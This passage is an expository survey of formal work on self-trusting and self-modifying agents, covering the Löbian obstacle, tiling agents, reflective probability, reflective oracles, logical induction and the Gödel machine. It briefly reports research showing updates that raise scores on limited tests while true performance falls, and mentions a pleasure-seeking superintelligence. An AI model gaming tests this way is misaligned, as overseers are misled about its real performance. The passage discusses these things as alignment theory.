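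The false belief can affect what the agents do. In Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox", the agents' goal is for someone to press a button eventually. Each agent can press it or leave it to a successor. The successor will act only on a proof that someone will press the button, so the agent can prove that leaving it is good enough. Every agent reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button.

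### A countdown from an unspecified number

Another solution replaces the sequence of theories with a single theory that contains an unspecified number, κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called it parametric polymorphism, after the programming term for code that works the same way for every type of data. Let *T*<sub>κ</sub> be *T* plus the following assumption for each statement φ(κ): if *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves φ(κ) and κ is greater than 0, then φ(κ − 1) is true.

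Suppose the lift agent takes an action only if *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves that there will be no accident in the next κ steps. It considers spending one step on installing a successor with the same theory and the same rule:

1. The agent proves directly that there will be no accident during the installation.
2. The successor will act only if *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves that κ safe steps will follow.
3. By the new assumption, at least κ − 1 safe steps really will follow.
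4. Together with the installation, this makes κ safe steps, so the agent can approve the successor.

The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and the theory never gets weaker. If *T* is sound, the theory is also sound whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new assumption has no effect. If the theory is sound when κ is 5, then anything it proves about κ is true of 5. The assumption requires exactly this when κ is 6, so the theory is sound then too. The same argument applies from 6 to 7, and so on.

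An outside observer can conclude from this that the lifts will be safe forever, but the agent cannot, because it would have to prove its own theory sound for every value of κ. The designer also has to express the goal as a condition that holds for a limited number of steps. This is easy for "no accidents" and harder for a goal with no deadline, such as finding a cure for a disease.

### Vingean reflection

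Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named the general problem in "Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents" (2015). Vingean reflection is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, whose particular choices one cannot predict. Fallenstein and Soares studied formal proof as a simple model of extremely reliable reasoning, hoping the lessons would carry over to real AI systems, which they did not expect to act only on proofs.

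*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) recounts a 2014 result that some proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove certain basic properties. Soares then gives a similar proof for causal graphs (diagrams of which events influence which others) with a particular structure.

The agents in Soares's report are "meliorizers", which depart from a default plan only when they can prove that an alternative is better. This makes them cautious, but they may keep a poor plan when a much better one is available because they cannot prove that it is better. They also need provable facts about their environment, which are easier to find for a simulated lift than for one with real cables and passengers.

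### Limits on the length of proofs

A real successor can search only for proofs up to some length. For any fixed limit *k*, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ in at most *k* symbols, then φ". It could in principle do this by checking every string up to that length, and much shorter proofs often exist, but they get longer as *k* grows. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that the shortest proof that no contradiction appears within *k* symbols grows almost in proportion to *k*. An agent that relies on such proofs therefore needs a longer limit than its successor's, or one not much shorter, so a ladder of proof lengths replaces the ladder of theories.

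In a paper first posted in 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, suppose a single general argument in *T* shows, for every large *k*, that if φ(*k*) has a proof within the length limit, then φ(*k*) is true. Then *T* proves φ(*k*) within that limit once *k* is large enough. Limiting the length of an agent's proofs therefore does not by itself remove the obstacle.

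Critch's theorem rests on four assumptions about how efficiently a proof system handles proofs. One is that the system can verify any proof with a second proof whose length is proportional to that of the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a weaker assumption is enough, in which the second proof's length may grow as a fixed power of the first's.

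The theorem can also create trust between programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When it meets a copy of itself, a proof of cooperation would lead both copies to cooperate, so the claim that they will cooperate is self-fulfilling. By the bounded theorem, each copy finds such a proof if its limit is large enough. But this trust covers only one conclusion, and the lift agent needs to trust every conclusion its successor may reach.

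### What a proof of one's own consistency is worth

Even if *T* could prove its own consistency, the proof would not reassure anyone who doubted *T*, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. A consistent theory can also prove that it is inconsistent. If *T* is consistent, it cannot disprove the statement "*T* is inconsistent", so adding that statement to *T* produces another consistent theory, which proves its own inconsistency.

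An independent reason to believe that *T* is consistent would still be valuable. Suppose *T* describes the lifts exactly enough to prove what happens at each step, and it proves that no door will ever open onto an empty shaft. If a door were going to do so at step 900, *T* would prove that too, and would be inconsistent. So if *T* is consistent, the theorem is true. An agent whose theory is *T* plus Con(*T*) can therefore approve a successor that uses *T*, as long as the goal is to avoid something that can be checked for at every step.

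The agents on the bottomless ladder could safely pursue a goal of this kind despite their false belief, because their theories are consistent. The goal of eventually pressing a button is different, because no single step can show that the button will never be pressed.

### Willard's self-verifying theories

From 1993 onwards, Dan Willard developed theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they contain too little arithmetic. In one family, the theory can use particular products, such as 3 × 4 = 12, and can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but it cannot prove that any two numbers have a product.

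Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. The usual proofs of Gödel's and Löb's theorems encode proofs as numbers and require a theory that can prove certain very large numbers exist.

Each of Willard's theories proves its own consistency in a single step, because it has an axiom stating that no contradiction can be derived from its axioms, including that one. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic would make it inconsistent. Willard proved that his weaker theories remain consistent, but his proof uses stronger mathematics from outside them. The reassurance comes from that outside proof, since the theories simply assume their own consistency as an axiom.

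The theories also have practical drawbacks. Those that keep addition prove their own consistency only for a restricted method of proof that does not allow general use of intermediate results. A theory that covers ordinary proofs has to give up even the claim that every number has a next one. A lift agent with a theory this weak could not prove that a calculation needing *n*² steps would finish for every *n*, because it could not prove that *n*² always exists.

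### Artemov's series of statements

The logician Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. Con(PA) is a single formula stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) instead treats consistency as an infinite series of statements: "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. PA proves each statement in the series, although it cannot prove Con(PA), which covers them all.

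Artemov proves the series with a "selector proof", which has two parts. The selector is a program that takes a number and produces a PA proof of the corresponding statement. The verifier is one finite PA proof that the selector always succeeds. For consistency, the selector works as follows:

1. Given a proof *D*, it finds which of PA's axioms *D* could have used. There are only finitely many.
2. It writes out a PA proof that those axioms are consistent.
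3. It concludes that *D* does not prove 0 = 1.

In *Provability of Consistency*, a message to an email list on the foundations of mathematics, Heck (2019) objected to an earlier version. The argument needs a different definition of truth for each level of complexity in the formulas of *D*, so Heck regarded it as only a proof schema, a pattern with infinitely many cases. Another message, *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, called Artemov's position tenable but not new, and noted that logicians tend to resist treating a schema as a single finite object.

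The verifier partly answers this, because it is a single finite proof and does more than confirm each case. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* gives the example of the theorem that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. PA can confirm this for any particular number by calculation, but it doesn't follow that PA can prove the calculation will always succeed.

For consistency, however, a verifier is easy to construct. A trick selector tests whether *x* encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement the selector needs. Gadsby's survey states the general rule that a theory *T* can prove the consistency of a theory *W* in this sense exactly when *T* proves Con(*T*) → Con(*W*). When *T* and *W* are the same, *T* only has to prove "if *T* is consistent,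 then *T* is consistent".

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, rejects the trick selector because no genuine mathematical argument for consistency lies behind it. He answers the objection that an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency by saying that the informal argument comes first and would fail for such a theory. On his account, the formal version only confirms that the argument used no axioms from outside the theory. This defence is reasonable, but it means the reassurance comes from the informal argument.

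Artemov concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. It may do so for a system that checks its proofs one at a time, but it does not help the lift agent approve a successor in advance. The verifier establishes that *T* proves every statement in the series. To conclude that they are all true, the agent would have to move from □φ to φ, which Löb's theorem blocks. Selector proofs cannot take the agent up the ladder either, because PA cannot prove the consistency of PA plus Con(PA) this way.

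### Trusting on evidence

Critics of research on the Löbian obstacle have concluded that the obstacle may never matter in practice. People trust their own reasoning without proving it sound, and an agent might do the same. If a million of its past conclusions have turned out true, it has good reason to expect the next one to be true. Programmers also verify useful facts about particular programs every day, even though no method works for all programs.

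Defenders reply that ordinary confidence is not enough for a system that changes itself many times. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious error, a billion changes would produce about 1,000 of them. To keep the chance of any serious error below 1 percent, the risk from each change would have to be no more than about 1 in 100 billion. It would take about 300 billion trials without an error to establish this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone.

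The calculation is right, but it assumes a billion separate changes that nobody can undo. A system could make fewer changes and keep old versions to compare with new ones. Proofs also depend on assumptions about hardware and the outside world that only evidence can support. The defenders' case is strongest for changes to a system's goals or to the part that judges later changes, where keeping old versions may not help. Tests can also mislead over many rounds. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a chain of updates that each raise the score on limited tests while true performance falls.

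Some researchers have tried to describe how a system could trust its own reasoning based on evidence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a system that estimates quantities from arguments that later arguments can overturn. If the system learned that a good argument for a high estimate existed, it could raise its estimate before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, although nobody had proved at the time that such a system could work.

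*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes that an agent should have strong evidence for its beliefs but need not always know whether it knows something. Its logic of belief drops the rule that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. That rule corresponds to the third fact in the proof of Löb's theorem, so the proof fails without it. An agent that acts only on proofs in *T* cannot avoid Löb's theorem this way, because the third fact is true of provability in *T* whether the agent accepts it or not.

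*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also gives up exact self-verification and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### Tiling without proof

Demski and colleagues replace proof with expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. A design tiles if agents that follow it trust their later selves in this sense.

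Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent responds to an observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In one version, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that results depend only on the agent's outward actions. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call this theorem unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen everything has no later decisions to trust.

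The other version chooses one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose twice between a red and a green button, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 on average and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although it would do better by making itself press green both times.

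Demski and colleagues assume that the agent does not face such problems and that each self-modification changes only one later response. They then prove that the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself, even though it does not know what it will later do. It knows only that it will follow the same decision rule, as the Vingean principle requires.

The proof has an acknowledged weakness. The agent must know how good its best future action will be, or overestimate it, without knowing which action that is. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows some error in the agent's estimate. The agent may then prefer a self-modification, but by no more than the size of the error. That preference disappears entirely only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns,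 which the argument does not guarantee.

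## A reasoner that assigns probabilities to its own beliefs

An agent that acts on probabilities instead of proofs needs to know what its own probabilities are. If it gives a 90 percent probability to the statement that a lift is safe, it should also give a high probability to the statement "I give a 90 percent probability to the lift being safe". No consistent reasoner can have this kind of self-knowledge in exact form for every statement, even though it seems easy for an agent to read a number it already holds.

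### Why exact knowledge fails

The trouble comes from a sentence *G*, which means "The probability I assign to this sentence is below one half". Gödel's method lets anyone build such a sentence in a language that can describe the reasoner's probabilities. Let P(*G*) be the probability that the reasoner gives it, and suppose the reasoner is certain of every true statement about its own probabilities:

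- If P(*G*) is below one half, the reasoner is certain of this. But this is exactly what *G* means, so it is certain of *G*, and P(*G*) is 1.
- If P(*G*) is one half or more, the reasoner is certain of that too. It is therefore certain that *G* is false, and P(*G*) is 0.

Each case leads to a contradiction. The reasoner is in the same position as someone who must enter a prediction into Ismael's box, which always flashes the light they didn't predict.

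A weaker rule is that whoever is certain of something is also certain of being certain. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even this rule leads to a contradiction if it belongs to the reasoner's own theory and the reasoner is certain of whatever that theory proves. The proof uses a sentence λ that means "I am not certain of this sentence":

1. The reasoner is certain that if it is certain of λ, then λ is false, because of what λ means.
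2. So if it were certain of being certain of λ, it would be certain that λ is false.
3. By the rule, if it is certain of λ, it is certain of being certain of λ, and so certain that λ is false. It cannot be certain of both λ and its denial, so it is not certain of λ.
4. But λ means just that. The theory has now proved λ, so the reasoner is certain of λ after all.

A reasoner might still in fact be certain of all its certainties. The proof rules out only a theory that includes this as a rule about the reasoner.

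### Knowing a probability to within any margin

In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that giving up a tiny amount of precision removes the contradiction. Their reflection principle covers every statement φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

The interval is open, so it excludes its endpoints. A reasoner that gives the lift a 90 percent chance of being safe is certain that the probability it assigns lies between 0.89 and 0.91, and between 0.899999 and 0.900001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.9. It is also never wrong about its own probabilities by a measurable amount. If P(φ) is above *b*, the reasoner assigns zero probability to P(φ) being *b* or less.

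The problem sentence *G* can now have only one probability, one half. If P(*G*) were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that it was between 0.3 and 0.5, and so certain of *G*, which would make P(*G*) 1. If P(*G*) were 0.6, the reasoner would be certain that *G* was false, which would make P(*G*) 0. But every open interval around one half contains numbers both below and above it. The reasoner can therefore give a 50 percent chance to P(*G*) being below one half by less than any positive fraction, and a 50 percent chance to its being at or above one half, which makes P(*G*) one half.

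The main theorem applies to any consistent formal theory that covers fractions, once a symbol for the reasoner's probabilities is added to its language. It guarantees that some assignment of probabilities to all statements in the enlarged language satisfies the reflection principle, gives probability 1 to everything the theory proves, and is coherent. An assignment is coherent if the reasoner could have produced it by spreading its belief over complete and consistent descriptions of how things are.

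The proof shows that some assignment of probabilities is consistent with the probabilities it gives to statements about itself. For *G* alone, we can draw a graph with the reasoner's actual probability on the horizontal axis and the probability it should have, if it knows its actual one, on the vertical axis. The graph is at 1 for every value below one half and at 0 for every value above it. At exactly one half, the reflection principle allows any probability from 0 to 1, so a vertical line joins the two parts. That line crosses the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, at one half. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a similar crossing when the graph has a dimension for every statement in the language.

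The result also matters for logic. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent language of this kind can define its own truth, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". One response is to treat some sentences, including many ordinary statements, as neither true nor false, but such a language cannot express which sentences those are. The four authors worked on the problem at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain its own probabilities but not its own truth.

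The theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists, but no program can compute one if the theory includes arithmetic. If a program could, a variant of Contrary, the program that defeats any supposedly perfect predictor, could compute the probability that it will print "red" and then do whichever is less likely, printing "red" or not. The theory can prove which word the variant prints, so the probability should be 0 or 1, and the computed value would be wrong by at least a half.

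*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the reasoner must assign probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the reflection principle stated in its own language. The reasoner is therefore certain that this claim is false, even though an outside mathematician can see that its reports about itself are accurate. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to decide whether to trust a successor built the same way.

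### An oracle that may answer at random

Programs that predict each other have a similar difficulty. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, the first will choose whatever the second does and the second will choose the opposite of the first, so no pair of choices is consistent with both predictions.

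*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this by letting some predictions be random. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult in a single step. The paper's oracle takes a machine and a number *p*. It answers "yes" if the machine's chance of printing 1 is greater than *p* and "no" if it is smaller. If the chance is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. The machine may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

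Consider a machine that asks whether its own chance of printing 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite. It prints 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". Let *q* be the chance that the oracle answers "yes", so that the machine prints 1 with a chance of 1 − *q*:

- If *q* is above one half, the machine prints 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer "no", which makes *q* zero.
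- If *q* is below one half, the machine prints 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer "yes", which makes *q* one.
- If *q* is one half, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. The definition lets the oracle answer randomly with any odds at the threshold, but for this machine the odds must be even. If the machine asked about a threshold of 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 20 percent of the time, so that the machine printed 1 exactly 80 percent of the time.

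The oracle is right about the machine's probability of printing each number, but it does not predict which number the machine will print. The oracle gives a random answer and the machine reverses it, so nobody could have known the number before the oracle answered.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that meets this standard for every machine that is certain to finish. An agent can use it to make decisions. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, and the agent scores these as 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a machine that prints 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. The oracle answers "no", so the agent takes action 0. The agent can use the same method when its environment contains other agents that consult the oracle about it, even though simulating them could go on forever.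 Fallenstein and colleagues showed that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle.

No computer can be such an oracle, because another variant of Contrary would defeat it, but a computer can approach one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls a function limit computable if a program can give preliminary answers at any time and these eventually settle on the right value. The program doesn't have to show when they have settled.

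### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction replaces the oracle, which no computer can run, with an algorithm that a computer can run, though the algorithm's probabilities are wrong for a while. It deals with uncertainty about facts that follow from what the reasoner already knows. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

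In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents means a 75 percent probability. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every statement. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. For example, by day *n* it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

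Traders look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day spends some money before the proof appears, and afterwards gains 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If a theorem shows that φ or ψ is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and will be worth at least $10.

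A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A loss or gain is possible if the theorems published so far have not ruled it out. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and any reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

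Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets it. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, giving each a budget so that none can lose without limit. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, however the statements turn out. These gains total at most $1 over all time.

Such prices exist only because the amount a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price. Otherwise a trader could buy shares in the problem sentence whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell them whenever it was 50 cents or more, so it would trade at every price. The rule limits how precisely a trader can react to a price, much as the 2013 reflection principle limits precision by leaving out the endpoints.

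### The price of the problem sentence

A logical inductor can assign prices to statements about its own prices. The introspection theorem covers any series of statements that an efficient program can write out, one for each day. If the price of the day's statement is inside a given range by at least a small margin, the inductor prices "today's price for this statement is in that range" at close to $1. If the statement's price is outside the range by at least that margin, the inductor prices the claim at close to zero. Both the margin and the error shrink towards zero as the days pass. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor learns to price "the *n*th digit is a 7" at about 10 cents on day *n*. It also learns to price "my price for this is between 9 and 11 cents" at nearly $1.

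The problem sentence also becomes a series. Sentence *n* means "my price on day *n* is below 50 cents". The prices in this table are invented, but they follow the course that the theory predicts:

| Day | Price of that day's sentence | Truth of the sentence | Profit on one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cents | True | A buyer gains 80 cents |
| 2 | 70 cents | False | A seller gains 70 cents |
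| 50 | 46 cents | True | A buyer gains 54 cents |
| 10,000 | 49.999 cents | True | A buyer gains 50.001 cents |

Traders can easily exploit early errors, so the market has to correct them. A trader can take almost none of the profit that the last row appears to offer. Suppose a trader buys a full share at 49 cents, sells a full share at 51 cents, and changes its order evenly in between. At 49.999 cents it buys a thousandth of a share and gains a twentieth of a cent. A trader that switches more sharply would gain more, so the price has to move closer to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the day's sentence converges to 50 cents. If the sentence names 80 cents instead, its price converges to 80 cents, and the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning close to 80 percent.

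The price of a single sentence from the series changes over time. Sentence 10,000 costs about 50 cents shortly before day 10,000 and on the day itself. Afterwards, the calculation that determines whether it is true has finished, and the price goes to $1 or $0 once a proof or disproof appears.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to a person whose friend can read their beliefs with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that "you will assign this claim a probability below 80 percent at 10 o'clock tomorrow". The more confident the person becomes in the claim, the more reason they have to doubt it, and vice versa. Their probability therefore ends up so close to 80 percent that they can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

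### Trust in later beliefs and in the theory

A logical inductor's current prices should about equal the prices it expects to assign later. If it gives a one in four chance that a sentence's price will be 80 cents next month and a three in four chance that it will be 20 cents, the price today should be about 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35 cents. Otherwise a trader could profit from the difference.

The self-trust theorem shows, roughly, that the inductor assigns a statement a probability of at least about *p*, conditional on later assigning it a probability above *p*. For example, the inductor might currently assign a 30 percent probability to a lift being safe. But conditional on its later assigning 95 percent, its current probability that the lift is safe is at least about 95 percent.

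The theorem has an exception for trick sentences. Let φ mean "my price for this on a certain later day will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that its later price will be exactly 50 cents, it correctly concludes that φ is false. If it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about one half. So it can generally rely on its later judgement and still see where that judgement will be mistaken.

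Löb's theorem prevents the lift agent of the previous section from proving that whatever its successor proves is true. The logical inductor doesn't need such a proof, because it expects its later conclusions to be right about as often as their probabilities suggest. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as "strong trust", which is fair, though the trust is approximate and takes time to develop. The trust applies to later days of the same market. A successor with a rewritten program would be a different reasoner, and the theorem behind this trust gives no reason to trust it.

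The inductor learns to trust its underlying theory in a similar way. If that theory is Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price on day *n* of "no contradiction has a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols" approaches $1 as *n* grows. Each of these statements is a theorem, although confirming it by search might take longer than the age of the universe. The statements are easy to write out, so a trader could profit if their prices stayed well below $1.

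A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would also pass this test. The inductor does better. If an efficient program can list a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to "theory *n* is inconsistent" by day *n*, even if the shortest contradiction is too long to find by then.

The inductor never becomes certain that no proof in Peano arithmetic, however long, reaches a contradiction. Neither that statement nor its negation is provable in the theory, and the inductor's price for any such statement settles strictly between $0 and $1. For an agent that runs lifts for a known number of years, it is probably enough to trust that proofs up to any chosen length are free of contradiction.

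### What the theorems leave out

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. A market that set absurd prices for its first million days and then followed the algorithm could still meet the criterion. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that an inductor's report about itself is accurate on any particular day.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any logical inductor, no program can calculate a deadline for every theorem and every price below $1, after which the theorem's price stays above that level. If such a program existed, a statement with no proof would miss one of its deadlines, because its price settles below $1. Anyone could then find out whether a statement has a proof by searching for one while watching for a missed deadline. Gödel's and Turing's results imply that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic.

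The algorithm also requires far too much computation for practical use, because it has to simulate a growing number of traders and find suitable prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical" and offer it as a theoretical ideal to guide the design of usable methods. A user who cares about only one conjecture also has no way to direct the algorithm's computation toward it.

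Accurate probabilities also do not guarantee good actions. A lift agent could know exactly how likely an accident was and open the doors anyway, if its goals did not include avoiding accidents. Even an agent with sensible goals has to compare what would follow from each of its options, including those it will reject. If it can work out that it will not open the doors, then asking what would happen if it did means reasoning from a premise it knows to be false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. Garrabrant and colleagues left open how well an inductor handles such questions.

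### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent work applies these tools to agents that act among other agents. An agent that learns from experience can discover how another behaves only if it initially assigns nonzero probability to the other's actual behavior, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when both agents are learning about each other, because each has to consider the possibility that the other is modeling it. Reflective oracles help because they can answer questions about machines that consult them.

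*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for machines with any finite set of possible outputs, not just 0 and 1. It also considers versions of the ideal agent AIXI that are uncertain about their own strategy and have to predict it. In this approach, all the agents must consult the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, because the oracle's random answers help keep the agents' predictions consistent, and separately built agents would have no obvious reason to share those answers.

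In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict their own actions along with what they will observe, so each has to learn about itself as one more part of the world. Self-prediction can change how an agent treats others that run similar programs. For example, suppose two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as unrelated to its own will refuse, because refusing earns more whatever the other does. But an agent that has learned that the other matches its choice 90 percent of the time expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from refusing, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above five in seven.

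*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proves that idealised agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of each other, in which each models the other's model of it, and so on without end. Like the reflective oracle, these agents are a standard for real systems to approach. *Math for AI safety* presents logical induction as one way for programs that search for proofs about each other to tell likely unproved statements from absurd ones.

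### Whether such a reasoner is autoscient

Calibration is not enough for complete self-knowledge. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. If a machine has eight switches that are up half the time, it can be perfectly calibrated by giving each switch a 50 percent chance of being up, yet know nothing about its present state.

The introspection theorem requires much more, because the inductor must become nearly certain of the correct range for its own prices. The inductor is also an ordinary program, so the theory it reasons about can contain a full description of it. It could therefore know its own program exactly and, in the long run, its own beliefs to within any margin. That comes close to Porter's "complete knowledge of its inner workings", although some uncertainty about the problem sentence remains, which no consistent reasoner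 could remove.

But "autoscient" describes what a system knows now, and a logical inductor is not guaranteed to know itself well on any particular day. It might be better to call it autoscient in the limit. Bostrom's standard of general understanding is easier to meet in that it allows errors of detail, but harder in that a system must already have the knowledge when it changes itself.

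## A program that rewrites itself only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite all of its own software, but only after proving that the change is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed it in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine is the most explicit design for a system with the kind of power over itself that Bostrom imagined, because it specifies what the system can change, what it knows and when it may act.

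### The parts of the machine

The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can be any existing method. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to the software, including changes to itself. It reasons from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, and how each instruction changes the memory
- the full text of the program the machine starts with
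- the environment, with probabilities where its reactions are uncertain
- the rewards for various events and the costs of acting and computing
- the goal, usually the highest expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The second item is possible for the same reason that a program can print itself.

The searcher tries short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. It works in rounds and gives each technique running time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance. A technique with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gets one step in the tenth round, two in the eleventh and 1,024 in the twentieth. If some technique finds proofs quickly, the searcher takes longer than that technique would alone by at most a constant factor, but this factor is around 10<sup>30</sup> for a technique written in 100 binary digits. The machine may later install a faster searcher, but it has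 to find its first proof with the slow one.

Each proposed change is a "switch program" that would rewrite the machine's software. The machine runs it only after proving a target theorem, which states that running the switch program at a given future moment has a higher expected utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.

### One rewrite from proposal to switch

Suppose a Gödel machine stamps letters for 1,000,000 steps and gets a reward of 1 for each letter. Its solver stamps a letter every 20 steps, but its mechanical arm could stamp one every 5. A rewrite might go as follows:

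1. A proof technique writes a switch program that would replace all the software with a simple loop that stamps at full speed. It proposes to switch at step 200,000.
2. Installing the loop takes 1,000 steps, during which the arm is idle. The searcher proves that the remaining 799,000 steps are enough for 799,000 / 5 = 159,800 letters.
3. The searcher also needs an upper limit on what continuing could achieve. The axioms imply that finding and checking another proof would take at least 2,000 steps, in which the old solver would stamp 100 letters. Even if a perfect program then took over instantly, it could stamp only 798,000 / 5 = 159,600 more, for a total of 159,700.
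4. Since 159,800 is greater than 159,700, the searcher has proved the target theorem. At step 180,000, a checking routine confirms that the proof ends with a statement of the right form and that there is still time to switch.
5. The machine waits for step 200,000 and runs the switch program, which overwrites everything, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber expected machines to stop searching for proofs only in "uninteresting" environments, such as one where the best policy is to keep repeating an action that activates a pleasure centre. Bostrom's pleasure-seeking superintelligence is in such an environment.

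A loop that stamped a letter every 10 steps would produce 79,900 letters, about twice the 40,000 that the old solver would produce without a rewrite. But the argument above would not justify installing it, because continuing the search might lead to as many as 159,700. Before installing the loop, the machine would have to prove something about what its own searcher would find.

### The global optimality theorem

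Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite made in this way is globally optimal, meaning that starting the rewrite has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short, since the target theorem already compares the rewrite with continuing the search, including every rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore does not have to adopt the first small improvement it finds.

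This guarantee is weaker than "global" suggests. It compares the rewrite only with what this searcher would go on to find, so a better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. It concerns expected utility, so an optimal rewrite can still turn out badly. The machine may also never rewrite itself, because it keeps running its original solver unless it proves a target theorem.

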